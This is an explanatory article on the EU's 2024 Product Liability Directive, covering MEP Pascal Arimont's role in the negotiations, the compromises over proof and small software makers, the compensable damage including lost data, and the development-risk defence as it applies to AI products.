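# Pascal Arimont and the EU Product Liability Directive of 2024: the December 2023 deal, its adoption and four of its provisions

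## How the deal was reached and adopted, and what Arimont said about it

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 is the European Union's law on compensation for people harmed by defective products. It replaces a 1985 law and extends the old rules to software, including AI systems. The European Parliament, whose members EU citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, which represents the governments of the member states, made the law together. Their negotiators agreed on its content on 14 December 2023. Pascal Arimont, a Belgian member of Parliament from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), was one of Parliament's two lead negotiators. He described the law as a balance between what injured people need and what businesses deserve.

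### Liability without fault, and its extension to software

In most compensation claims, an injured person has to show that somebody was careless. Council Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive) removed that requirement for defective products. As the law firm Wiggin explains in *Product Liability*, the claimant must show only that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. Lawyers call this no-fault or strict liability. If bad wiring in a kettle starts a fire, the maker cannot avoid liability just by showing that its staff inspected every kettle with care. In the preamble to the new Directive, EU lawmakers still hold that only such a rule divides the risks of modern production fairly.

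The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, dated 28 September 2022, began the revision. The Commission, the EU's executive, which drafts EU laws, saw two main weaknesses in the old rules: it was unclear whether "product" covered software, and injured people struggled to gather evidence about technically complex goods.

Software now explicitly counts as a product. Under the preamble in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which contains the text Parliament finally approved, this applies whether the software is stored on a device, run in the cloud or supplied as a subscription service. The provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A digital service, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, can count as a component if the product needs it to work. Information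 is not a product, so the rules don't cover the content of an e-book or source code on its own. They also exclude free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into something it sells is liable for defects in it.

A product counts as defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider, among other things, the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), an official summary of the text. This matters particularly for AI systems, whose behaviour may change after customers buy them.

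### From the committee vote to publication

Parliament and the Council must pass an identical text before a proposal of this kind becomes law. Each first adopts its own version, called a mandate. Their negotiators then meet with the Commission in a trilogue. The Commission defends its draft and suggests compromise wording, but the agreement is between Parliament and the Council. Between these meetings, officials work through the text line by line in a four-column table, with one column for each institution's version and one for the draft compromise.

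Parliament gave the product liability file to two committees jointly. Arimont was co-rapporteur for the Legal Affairs Committee, and Vlad-Marius Botoş, a Romanian member of the liberal Renew group, was co-rapporteur for the Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee. As co-rapporteurs, they drafted Parliament's position and negotiated for it.

The two committees adopted their mandate on 9 October 2023 by 33 votes to 2, as Agence Europe reported in *Product liability, MEPs adopt their position*. Negotiators from Parliament and from Spain, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, reached agreement at only their second political meeting, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council reach provisional agreement on product liability*. Officials had done much of the work beforehand, in the six technical meetings they had held by 7 December.

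The provisional deal still needed formal approval from the member states and Parliament. The member states' ambassadors in Brussels confirmed it on 24 January 2024, according to an information note from the Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Parliament's two committees followed on 22 February, by 40 votes to 2. The plenary vote took place on 12 March, although Agence Europe's *Product liability, MEPs give green light to European Parliament/EU Council agreement* (2024) had put it in April. Parliament approved the deal by 543 votes to 6, with 58 abstentions, according to both its own record and Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves interinstitutional agreement on revision of product liability directive* (2024). At least eight of the abstentions came from the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists, according to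 the breakdown in *2022/0302(COD) Liability for defective products*, a page on the EU legislation tracker Parltrack.

After the March vote, the lawyer-linguists, who check the legal drafting and the translations, still had to revise the text. Parliament approved their corrected version, known as a corrigendum, on 17 September 2024, after the European elections. The Council adopted the law in October, and representatives of both institutions signed it on 23 October. EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2022/0302/COD COM (2022) 495* gives 18 November as the publication date. By 9 December the Commission had announced in *EU adapts product liability rules to digital age and circular economy* (2024) that the rules were in force, though they apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

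### Arimont's statements

Arimont commented on the deal in the European Parliament's December 2023 press release, *Deal to better protect consumers from damages caused by defective products*. He said the revised law aimed "to strike the right balance" between remaining an effective instrument for victims and giving businesses the legal certainty they deserve in a market changing quickly because of digitalisation, the circular economy and global value chains.

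Arimont had used almost the same sentence in October, before the trilogue began. Agence Europe quoted him then on the "right balance" between the same two aims, and the sentence ended with the same three forces. He was already applying it to Parliament's opening position, so it is very weak evidence of what the negotiations changed. A slightly different version of the October statement appears in the press release that PubAffairs Bruxelles republished as *Better protection for consumers against damages by defective products*. There, Arimont said that the revision sought this balance "like its predecessor", which would make balance a feature of the 1985 Directive too.

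He made similar remarks to German-language media in his home region, East Belgium. After the October vote, the broadcaster BRF reported that Arimont, as negotiator, had considered it important to balance consumer protection with what manufacturers could feasibly implement. In February 2024 he said only that the directive should be "equal to the challenges of the moment" for consumers and businesses.

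On the day of the plenary vote, Arimont said in a Parliament press release, republished by IEU Monitoring (2024), that the directive made defective software, apps and AI a ground for liability "while protecting innovation among digital sector start-ups". He also called the framework future-proof. His fullest statement came out the same day in the EPP Group's *Protect consumers from flawed and broken products* (2024), where he called the vote "a great success for the EPP Group" and said that the law enabled injured people throughout Europe to claim compensation. They could already do so under the 1985 Directive, but the new directive covered more products and more types of damage, and helped claimants with proof.

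Botoş's emphasis was slightly different. In December he called the revision long awaited and wanted all Europeans to have the same rights to compensation, but he also asked for care so that the rules would encourage innovation. In March he spoke of relieving the burden on victims and giving businesses clarity. Andreas Schwab, who negotiated for the EPP in Botoş's committee, was the most open about the limits. The EPP Group quoted him as welcoming easier proof and collective claims, but adding that, because liability was already strict, the burden of proof on businesses "had to be limited to a reasonable extent".

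### The bargain over proof in complex cases

Schwab was referring to the hardest question in the legislation, how to prove a defect. Claimants must still do this under no-fault liability, although they don't have to prove carelessness. It is easy when a glass bottle explodes on the table, and the law lets the court presume a defect after such an obvious malfunction. It is harder when a car's parking software steers it into a wall, because the evidence is in code and logs that the driver may never see and could not interpret.

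As part of the remedy, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes that the product is defective. Parliament also wanted defendants to be able to demand evidence from claimants, a right useful to businesses, and the adopted text includes it.

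Disclosure may not be enough, and so all three institutions wanted a further presumption for claimants who face "excessive difficulties". They disagreed about what a claimant must show to obtain it. The competing versions stand side by side in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the negotiating table of 7 December:

| | What the claimant had to show, besides excessive difficulties |
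|---|---|
| Commission | The product contributed to the damage, and a defect, or its role as the cause, is likely |
| Parliament | It is possible that the product contributed to the damage, and a defect, or its role as the cause, is possible |
| Council | A defect, or a causal link between defect and damage, is likely |

The Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the main centre-left group, had fought for Parliament's version. In the S&D Group's *New liability rules for defective products fit for digital age*, a release on the October vote, the parking car served as the example: the driver would need to prove only the possibility that the software had a defect and that it caused the accident. The court would presume the rest. (Agence Europe got this rule backwards at the time, reporting that the defendant would have to prove a defect highly probable.)

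The Council objected that "possible" would create an imbalance, because a defendant would have to prove that something was impossible. It thought this came close to reversing the burden of proof. Parliament replied that its text required the claimant to bring relevant evidence, which would restore the balance. The Commission preferred the Council's wording.

The Council's objection is persuasive. Under every version, the defendant could rebut the presumption by proving that the product was sound. But almost any defect is possible in a complex program, so a test of possibility would have let nearly every claim of this kind through, leaving the defendant to prove that there was no defect. Parliament's answer addressed the quality of the evidence but did not raise the low threshold.

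The point was still open on 7 December. A week later Parliament announced that a court could presume a defect if the claimant faced excessive difficulties and the product was "likely to be defective". Parliament had lost on the threshold, which was back where the Commission had set it in 2022. Claimants still gained two things compared with the Commission's draft. They do not have to prove separately that the product contributed to the damage, and technical or scientific complexity is now the leading example of an excessive difficulty rather than the only kind recognised. Both changes were in the Council's mandate, so the Council did not simply represent the manufacturers' side in this exchange.

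For the driver of the parking car, the difference is between pointing to a defect that might explain the crash and persuading a judge that a defect probably does. The new Directive sets no percentage for "likely", so national courts will have to decide what the word means in practice.

### The bargain over small software makers

The other disputed point concerned the start-ups that Arimont mentioned in March, and here Parliament asked for the rule that favoured business. Its mandate exempted software manufacturers from liability if they were micro or small enterprises when they placed the software on the market. The EU defines these as companies with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. Partner and linked companies counted towards these limits, so that a large group could not use a small subsidiary to escape liability. The exemption also applied only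 where another business was liable for the same damage, so that the victim would still have someone to sue.

The Council's mandate had no such exemption, and on 7 December the two sides had still not agreed. The Commission then offered a compromise, which the new Directive keeps in substance. It moved the protection from victims' claims to later claims between companies. Normally, a manufacturer that has paid compensation can try to recover the money from the supplier of the faulty component, which lawyers call recourse. Under the compromise, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product cannot seek recourse from that company if it has agreed by contract not to.

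Suppose a firm of twelve people writes the speech module for a toy robot, and a defect in the module causes the robot to injure a child. Parliament's version would have let the family sue the toy maker but not the software firm. Under the new Directive, the family can sue either. If the toy maker pays, whether it can recover the money from the software firm depends on their contract. Even if the toy maker has waived that right, the family can still sue the software firm directly.

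The waiver is much weaker than the exemption Parliament wanted. An exemption would have protected every qualifying company automatically, whereas a waiver helps only those with the bargaining power to obtain one, and a small supplier often has little when dealing with a large customer. Companies can in general agree to give up claims against each other anyway, so the provision may add legal certainty more than new protection. Arimont's phrase about protecting innovation among start-ups is only partly accurate, because the protection depends on their customers' consent. Injured people can still claim against these companies, which Parliament had been willing to rule out.

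### Reactions

The S&D Group had called the "possible" test a major win in October, but the test had been dropped by December. Parltrack still lists members of the group among those who voted in favour, and a majority of 543 required support from both left and right. The S&D Group claimed credit for the coverage of software, saying it had led the opposition to "the right-wing block's resistance" to including all types of software. That is a rival's account, and by March Arimont was presenting the inclusion of software, apps and AI as one of the law's achievements.

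The legal scholar Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, called the change "nothing less than a complete overhaul" of the 1985 Directive. Besides the inclusion of software, he pointed to a shift in when courts assess a defect. Under the old law they looked strictly at the time of sale, while under the new one they take account of the control a manufacturer keeps afterwards, for instance through updates.

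### The companion law that never came

In its December 2023 release, Parliament said that an "upcoming AI Liability Directive", which the Commission had also proposed in 2022, would further protect consumers through fault-based rules. The directive was meant to give people access to information and ease the burden of proof when they sued over an AI system under ordinary national law, which requires them to prove carelessness. Such claims matter most where product liability does not apply, for example when an AI system discriminates against someone without injuring them.

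The preambles in both Parliament's and the Council's mandates still referred to this companion law, but the preamble that Parliament approved in September 2024 no longer did. In 2025 the Commission withdrew the proposal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

Parliament took up the question again on 22 October 2026, in a plenary debate on the global governance of AI. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the S&D Group, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covered the testing and development of AI. She compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes at home. But Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, said the EU already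 had a full rulebook in the AI Act, its 2024 regulation on the safety of AI systems, and accused Greens and Socialists of living on "a completely different planet".

Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, gave a more practical reason for the withdrawal. He said the Commission had supported the directive, but there was "a big reluctance by the Council" and no prospect of an early agreement. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that Síkela also pointed to the AI Act and the new Directive, which already cover certain aspects of liability.

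That defence is only partly convincing. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had answered it a few days earlier in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). He argued that fines under the AI Act can punish a company but do not compensate its victims. The new Directive does compensate victims, but only for listed kinds of damage caused by defective products. People with other claims still have to prove fault, which is hard when an AI system has acted on its own.

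The centre-right did not reject all liability rules. In the same debate, Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed an international inspection regime for AI that would include liability requirements. Stanciuc and Soares do not quote Arimont in their reports. He had spoken about AI on 13 March 2024, when Parliament approved the AI Act, the day after the product liability vote. In the EPP Group's *Pascal Arimont over Artificiële Intelligentie* (2024), he said that people should not fear AI but that lawmakers had to regulate its risks. He did not mention compensation. No later statement by him on AI liability has come to light, though he may have made one.

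## Which kinds of damage, including lost data, are compensated

Article 6 of the new Directive lets people claim, without proving fault, for death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The list is complete, so people cannot claim under this law if a defective product causes only some other kind of harm. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) also gives the right to compensation only to natural persons (human beings, not companies), though an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the victim's claim.

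Lost data is newly covered. The 1985 Directive already covered the other two kinds of damage, but more narrowly. Much of the detail is in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs of the preamble. Courts use these to interpret the articles, but the recitals do not create rights themselves.

### Death, injury and psychological harm

Compensation for death or injury includes funeral costs, medical bills and lost income. Where national law allows it, relatives who suffer because of the direct victim's death or injury can also claim.

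The 1985 Directive referred to "personal injuries" but did not mention psychological harm. The Commission's proposal added medically recognised harm to psychological health, and Parliament and the Council both kept it in their mandates. They disagreed on how serious the harm had to be and who had to certify it. The European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a directive on liability for defective products*, which Arimont and Botoş drafted, would have required certification by a court-appointed medical expert. The harm also had to be so grave that it affected the victim's general health and could not be resolved without therapy or medical treatment. The Council required only that the harm be medically recognised.

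Recital 21 of the new Directive is less strict than Parliament's version. Psychological harm must be medically certified, but the certificate need not come from a court-appointed expert. The harm must still affect the victim's general state of health, but only has to be such that it "could require" treatment. If defective driving software caused a crash that left a passenger with panic attacks, Parliament's recital would have required a court-appointed expert to confirm that the attacks would not stop without treatment. That would also have made it harder to settle the claim out of court. Under the final text, a certificate from the passenger's own doctor may be enough. On this point, Parliament had asked for less protection for victims than either the Commission or the Council.

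### Losses without a market price

The new Directive distinguishes between damage and the losses that follow from it. For example, a broken leg is damage, the hospital bill is a material loss, and the pain is a non-material loss. Article 6 covers all material losses that result from the listed damage, but covers non-material losses only to the extent that national law allows compensation for them.

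In its press release on the deal, the European Parliament said that MEPs "ensured, during the talks" that victims could claim for non-material losses too. But the sentence that extends the right to those losses comes from the Council's mandate, as shown in the four-column table of 7 December, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2023). Officials had already marked it as agreed, with small changes of wording, a week before the political deal. The table has the provision as Article 5a, its number before the final renumbering. Parliament's mandate defined damage there as "material losses", as the Commission's proposal had done, and left national rules on non-material damage as they were. MEPs may still have argued for the extension during the talks.

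The press release also listed psychological harm as an example of a non-material loss. Under Article 6, it is a form of personal injury, and it can lead to both material losses, such as a therapist's fees, and non-material losses, such as the suffering itself.

The practical gain is modest. The 1985 Directive left national provisions on non-material damage untouched, so a victim's right to compensation for pain depended on national law, as it still does. But where national law provides this compensation, victims can now claim it under the directive itself, without proving fault. A country that awarded it only to people who could prove carelessness would find that restriction hard to defend. The amounts will still differ between countries, because recital 23 requires "full and proper compensation" for material losses but leaves the method of calculation to the member states.

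### Property and the old limits

Article 9 of the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) restricted property claims in three ways. The damaged item had to be of a type ordinarily intended for private use, the injured person had to have used it mainly privately, and a lower threshold of 500 ECU applied (the ECU was the European unit of account that the euro later replaced one for one). Lawmakers set the threshold to avoid "litigation in an excessive number of cases".

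The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2022) listed the threshold among the rules that restricted claims too much. During the consultation, consumer organisations, NGOs and members of the public had asked for its removal, while industry wanted to keep it. The Commission dropped it, and neither mandate restored it for property. A person can now claim for a €200 worktop ruined by a fire in a defective toaster.

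The Commission expected the cost to be small. It estimated that removing the threshold, lengthening the period of liability and easing the burden of proof would together raise compensation across the EU by €0.2 million to €43.54 million a year. The estimate is very uncertain, since the top of the range is more than 200 times the bottom, but even the highest figure is low for a market of about 450 million people.

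The new Directive also drops both private-use tests and covers any property that a natural person owns, with three exceptions:

- **The defective product itself.** If a phone's battery fails and ruins only the phone, the owner has to rely on the law of sales, which gives consumers a right to repair, replacement or their money back.
- **A product that one of its own components damages**, if the manufacturer of the product built in or connected the component, or if this happened within that manufacturer's control. A car maker does not owe the price of the car under this law because defective brake software wrecked it. The 1985 Directive excluded only "the defective product itself", which left room for argument about components.
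- **Property used exclusively for professional purposes.** A van that a plumber also drives on holiday is covered, but a van that never leaves the job is not.

Parliament wanted to soften the last exception for microenterprises, the smallest class of business. Its recital would have encouraged member states to compensate them even for property they used only for work, but the final text contains no such encouragement.

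The new Directive also ends member states' option to cap a producer's total liability. The 1985 Directive let them set a cap of no less than 70 million ECU for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect. Article 15 of the new Directive forbids any limit on liability towards the injured person, whether in a contract or in national law, and recital 56 gives financial ceilings as an example. The change matters particularly for software, because a flaw in one copy is normally in every copy, and a single update can deliver it to millions of devices overnight.

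### Lost data

All three institutions agreed that people should be able to claim for lost data, which the 1985 Directive did not mention. Parliament's mandate covered "destruction or irreversible corruption" of data, but only if the material loss exceeded €1,000 and the data was not used even partly for professional purposes. The Council kept the Commission's broader wording, "loss or corruption", with no threshold, and excluded only data used exclusively for professional purposes.

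In October, Botoş had praised Parliament's version for balancing citizens' interests against legal clarity for businesses, including on the loss and corruption of data, in a committee press release that PubAffairs Bruxelles republished. But the word "irreversible" fitted badly with the recital in Parliament's text, which covered the cost of recovering and restoring files. Files that a specialist can restore are hardly irreversibly corrupted. The €1,000 threshold would also seldom have been met for the files that people most regret losing, such as pictures of a dead parent, because they have almost no market value.

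Negotiators had not settled the data clause by 7 December. According to the notes in the table, Parliament was to reconsider its position on reversible losses and the Council was to explore replacing "loss" with "destruction". The compromise text of 18 January, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), covers "destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes". Parliament gave up its threshold and the word "irreversible", and the Council accepted "destruction" and gave up coverage of data used partly for work.

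Under Recital 20, destroyed data does not lead to a material loss if the victim can get it back at no cost, for example from a back-up or by downloading it again, or if a company restores it. These examples come from Parliament's version of the recital, which would also have let courts reduce compensation for people who had carelessly failed to back up files when they could reasonably have been expected to do so. That sentence is not in the final text. A defendant can still try the argument, because Article 13 allows courts to reduce or refuse compensation where the injured person was also at fault, but the example in the recital on that article is a failure to install updates.

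The same recital distinguishes destroyed data from leaked data. If an intruder copies someone's medical file but leaves the original in place, the victim must rely on data protection law, chiefly the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If the intruder deletes the file by exploiting a security flaw that makes the product defective, the victim can claim compensation under the directive, and the manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by blaming the intruder. Parltrack's *Activities of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2022/0302(COD)* records an attempt by Leitão-Marques, a Portuguese member of the S&D Group, to remove this distinction by adding "theft or unauthorised copying" of data to the recital. Her amendment did not become part of Parliament's mandate.

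### An example: the freelancer's laptop

Suppose a freelance translator owns a laptop that she uses for work and at home. In 2027 she installs a newly released AI program to tidy her files. Because of a defect, the program overheats the laptop, burning out a part that costs €400 to replace, and wipes the drive. The drive held family photos, which a recovery firm can restore for €600, and an address book of friends and clients, which would cost €1,500 to rebuild. It also held films that she can download again for free.

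| | Parliament's mandate | Council's mandate | New Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, €400 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Family photos, €600 | Not covered: loss too small | Covered | Covered |
| Address book, €1,500 | Not covered: partly for work | Covered | Not covered: partly for work |
| Films, free to download | No material loss | No material loss | No material loss |
| Total | €400 | €2,500 | €1,000 |

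Under the 1985 Directive, she would probably have received no compensation. The repair cost is below the old threshold, she may well have used the laptop mainly for work, and lost data did not count as damage.

Whether she can claim for the laptop depends on how the program was installed. If the laptop's maker had installed it at the factory, it would be a component, and the second exception would exclude the laptop under all three texts. The same is true if the maker consented to another company adding the program. Merely making it technically possible to install such programs, or recommending certain brands, does not count as consent. The exception applies only to property, so she could still claim for the photos.

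In a real case, a recovery firm might charge one price for the whole drive, and a court would then have to decide how much of the bill was for the photos and how much for the address book. The new Directive gives no rule for this. If nobody could restore the photos, her material loss might be close to zero, and she could claim for distress only in a country whose law compensates distress over lost belongings.

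### Why the laptop counts and the address book does not

The translator uses both the laptop and the address book for a mix of work and personal matters, but the new Directive treats them differently. Recital 25 explains that the laptop is covered because people increasingly use the same property for private and professional purposes, and the law is meant to protect natural persons whenever they own the damaged property. This reasoning applies at least as well to data, since an address book or a calendar is more likely than a van to be used for both.

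Recital 22 gives a separate reason for excluding mixed-use data, "a potential risk of litigation in an excessive number of cases". Almost the same wording justified the 500-ECU threshold in 1985, and Parliament used it again in 2023 for its €1,000 threshold. The negotiators dropped that threshold but kept the justification for the professional-use exclusion.

The aim of limiting the number of court cases justifies a threshold much better than it justifies excluding data used for work. A threshold keeps out small claims, whatever the files were for. The exclusion allows a claim for €30 of private files but blocks one for €30,000 of files that a self-employed person also used at work. It does reduce the number of cases, but it does so by removing people with some of the largest losses. It may also create disputes, since defendants now have a reason to search a claimant's files for signs of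 work. The worry about too many cases is reasonable, because one faulty update can wipe many people's drives at once, but a low threshold for all data would have dealt with it more evenly.

This compromise fits Arimont's talk of balance, but those who lose out are mainly freelancers and others who work from their own devices.

### Harms outside the list

According to Recital 24, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. Pure economic loss is lost money that does not result from injury, damaged property or destroyed data, such as a fine that a user has to pay because a defective tax program miscalculated.

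It is less clear whether the directive covers income lost as a result of covered damage. The translator might lose a €2,000 contract because her laptop is away for repair. Article 6 covers "all material losses" resulting from the listed damage, which includes the damage to her laptop, so she could argue that the lost contract is covered. A defendant would reply that a law which excludes purely professional property was not meant to compensate lost professional income. Neither the article nor the recitals settle the question.

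The Council's mandate supplied the recital, but no institution had proposed to cover these harms, although the Commission had considered it. One option in its impact assessment would have compensated people for losses from data protection breaches, privacy infringements and discrimination, such as discrimination by AI recruitment software. Industry opposed no-fault liability for data protection breaches, partly because the GDPR already provides for compensation. Consumer organisations, public authorities and NGOs were more favourable. The Commission rejected the broader option because it considered other legislation better suited to such harms.

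The omission is significant for AI because many AI systems have no direct physical effects. They sort job applications, score borrowers or generate text about people, and their errors usually lead to lost opportunities or damaged reputations. Extending product liability to AI software helps a rejected applicant only if the rejection leads to damage on the list. The words "by themselves" leave that possibility open. An applicant who developed medically certified depression could argue that this was a personal injury, but would still have to prove a defect and its link to the illness.

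People keep their rights under other laws, which Article 6 expressly leaves unaffected. This answers the criticism fairly well for privacy, because the GDPR covers both material and non-material damage and is in that respect more generous than the new Directive. But the GDPR applies to organisations that process personal data or decide how to use it, and a company that only wrote the software may do neither. The answer is weaker for other harms. National law compensates a wider range of damage, but generally only if the claimant proves fault, which the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have made easier. The rejected applicant can sue the employer under discrimination law, but may have no practical claim against the developer whose program made the same mistake for a hundred other employers.

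## When a maker escapes liability because the defect could not have been discovered

A product can injure someone through a defect that nobody could have found at the time, which lawyers call a development risk. The 1985 Directive let producers escape liability in such cases, and the new Directive keeps this defence in Article 11(1)(e). The defence matters more for AI than for most products because researchers are still finding new ways AI systems fail.

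### What the defendant has to prove

The defence matters only once a court has found or presumed a defect. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2024) then requires the defendant to prove that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not make it possible to discover the defect. The defence fails if the evidence leaves the court in doubt.

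Under Recital 52, whether a defect could have been discovered depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible, not on what the defendant actually knew. Suppose a university group has published a test that reveals a fault in a type of battery. A small maker of those batteries that has never heard of the group cannot use the defence, even if none of its competitors run the test either.

This standard comes from *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), a European Court of Justice case about the United Kingdom's Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Act's test was what a producer of similar products might be expected to have discovered, and the Commission objected that this brought carelessness back into a no-fault system. The judges held that a producer must prove that even "the most advanced level" of knowledge would not have revealed the defect. The UK still won because,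 according to a summary of the case, *Commission v United Kingdom (Judgment)*, the Act contained an overriding provision on how to interpret it and so did not conflict with the 1985 Directive.

Because the knowledge must be "accessible", a defendant may escape liability if the only relevant paper appeared in an obscure journal in a language few specialists read. But the Spanish legal scholar Izquierdo Grau points out in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (2024) that machine translation and AI are making it harder to plead ignorance of research published elsewhere.

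Importers and distributors can also use the defence. The compromise text of January 2024 limited it to manufacturers, although the recital referred to all "economic operators". The limit was gone by September. This change makes sense because an importer could otherwise have been liable for a defect when the manufacturer was not.

### A compromise from 1985

The dispute over development risks goes back to thalidomide, a sedative sold in Germany from 1957. Doctors prescribed it to pregnant women for nausea, and about 4,000 babies were born with malformations. Izquierdo Grau writes that the company had run no animal or clinical trials, so it might well have failed today's test, which depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect.

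In 1976 the Commission proposed to make manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects. It argued that consumers would otherwise bear the risk without protection, whereas a producer could spread the cost over the price of all its products. In 1979 Parliament proposed to exempt manufacturers from liability for such defects. The member states could not agree either, and as a compromise the 1985 Directive gave producers this defence but let any state abolish it in its own law. A Commission report in 2000 listed this opt-out among three options given to states because their legal traditions differed. Only this option remains in the new Directive.

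### The time at which knowledge counts

Under the 1985 Directive, the defence depended on the state of knowledge when the producer put the product into circulation, so later research could not weaken it. The new Directive keeps the longer period that the Commission proposed in 2022. It refers to knowledge when the product reached the market or entered service, "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control".

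Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply software updates, itself or through another company, even if it never does. A kettle maker normally loses control when it sells the kettle, but the maker of a connected car may keep control for many years.

Parliament wanted to refer instead to "the last update supplied under the control of the manufacturer". On 7 December 2023, the draft agreement in the Council of the EU's negotiating table shortened this to "the last update". The Commission found Parliament's text acceptable, and the Council still had to check it. The compromise text that the Council circulated on 18 January drops the phrase and returns to the Commission's wording. Neither document gives a reason.

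Victims probably lost little from the change in wording. Parliament's version would have given courts a definite date, but it could also have rewarded neglect. A maker that could still issue updates but stopped in 2028 might have argued that research from 2029 did not count. That argument is harder to make under the final wording, because the maker still has control of the product.

### How the national opt-outs came back

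The Commission's proposal kept the defence but removed member states' right to abolish it. Izquierdo Grau reports that most respondents to the Commission's consultation had opposed deleting the defence, though legal scholars were more divided.

The Council restored the opt-outs. Parliament's mandate contained nothing similar, and the December table lists them only in the Council's column, with a note that Parliament was to check them further. The January compromise kept the Council's text almost unchanged, and that text became Article 18. The Council was partly defending national law, because member states that already had opt-outs wanted to keep them, but the result lets states protect victims better than the common rule does.

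Article 18 treats old and new opt-outs very differently. A state can keep an existing one, however broad, if it notifies the Commission of the text by 9 December 2026. A new or amended one must meet stricter conditions:

- It can cover only specific categories of products.
- It must serve a public interest, for which recital 59 gives public policy, public security and public health as examples.
- It must be proportionate, so it cannot go further than that aim requires.
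- The state must send the Commission the draft and a justification, then wait six months unless the Commission gives its opinion sooner. The opinion is not binding.

Finland has the broadest opt-out among the countries now changing their laws. It has never allowed the defence for any product. *Transposition Time Updates*, published by the law firm CMS in early 2026, describes a Finnish draft law that would keep that exclusion. Spain excludes the defence for medicines and food, while France and Germany have exceptions concerning blood products and pharmaceuticals.

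Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), another law firm's survey, describes national laws and plans as of 24 June 2026. Hungary had adopted its law, which restricts the defence for pharmaceuticals. Germany's draft kept the defence except for genetically engineered products. The draft probably did not need to mention medicines, because Germany has had a separate liability law for them since 1976 and the new Directive does not affect special liability systems that old. Denmark, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic planned to keep the defence. France and Spain had made no significant progress on transposing the Directive.

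None of these plans singles out AI. A person injured by an AI product could therefore face the defence in Sweden but not in Finland. Izquierdo Grau foresaw this kind of unequal treatment but expected the Commission's opinions to align national rules. That seems too hopeful, since states can ignore the opinions, and the procedure does not apply to existing opt-outs.

### Defects that arise after the sale

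Manufacturers have a separate defence under Article 11(1)(c) if the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. For example, a bicycle maker can use it if a workshop later ruins the brakes. Unlike the development-risk defence, it does not depend on whether anyone could have discovered the defect.

Article 11(2) removes the later-defect defence where the cause is software, a connected digital service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, if that cause is within the manufacturer's control. Parliament wanted to limit the rule on software and missing updates to the product's "reasonably expected lifespan". The Council had concerns, and the Commission thought the limit would make the extent of liability uncertain. The final text omits it. The Council added substantial modifications to the list of causes to close what it called a loophole.

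But Article 11(2) does not remove the development-risk defence. If an update in 2028 causes a smart thermostat to overheat a boiler, the maker cannot avoid liability by showing that the thermostat worked well when it was sold. In theory, the maker can still argue that nobody could have discovered the error. For an ordinary programming mistake, this argument would almost certainly fail, because competent testing would normally have found the mistake. The defence is a more serious obstacle for claimants when a product fails in a way that no researcher has yet described.

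### An example: the diagnostic tool

Suppose a company starts selling an AI tool in 2027 that looks for tumours in lung scans. In 2028 researchers publish the first report that such tools overlook a tumour when two harmless distortions occur in the same image. In 2029 the tool misses a patient's tumour for this reason, and her treatment starts too late. The maker has been updating the tool all along but has not corrected the fault. A court finds the tool defective.

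Whether the maker can use the defence depends on how the court reads the times joined by "or" in Article 11(1)(e). At least three readings are possible:

| Which time counts | Result for the patient injured in 2029 |
|---|---|
| Either time, as the maker chooses | The maker escapes, because nobody could have found the fault in 2027 |
| The time when the defect arose | The maker escapes if the fault was in the 2027 version, but not if an update introduced it after the 2028 paper |
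| The whole period of control, up to the injury | The maker is liable, because the fault was known by 2029 |

The literal reading favours the maker, because "or" normally means that a defendant need prove only one of the two things. Recital 59 repeats the "or". Article 7(2)(e), on the date for judging whether a product is defective, expressly moves that date to the end of control "where the manufacturer retains control". The defence contains no such condition, though lawmakers could have included one.

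However, recital 52 mentions only the period of control. The literal reading also makes the added words nearly useless for a fault that was there from the start. Knowledge normally grows, so if nobody could find the fault in 2029, nobody could have found it in 2027 either, and the maker would not need the later date. The middle reading avoids this by applying the later date to defects introduced by an update. It would also explain Parliament's interest in the last update, but the article does not expressly link the date to the origin of the defect.

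The patient can also argue, without relying on the "or", that by 2029 the defect was the lack of a correction, which the maker could have supplied after reading the 2028 paper. Article 11(2) recognises that a missing safety update can make a product defective. The maker would reply that she has only renamed the old fault and that, according to recital 51, the new Directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates.

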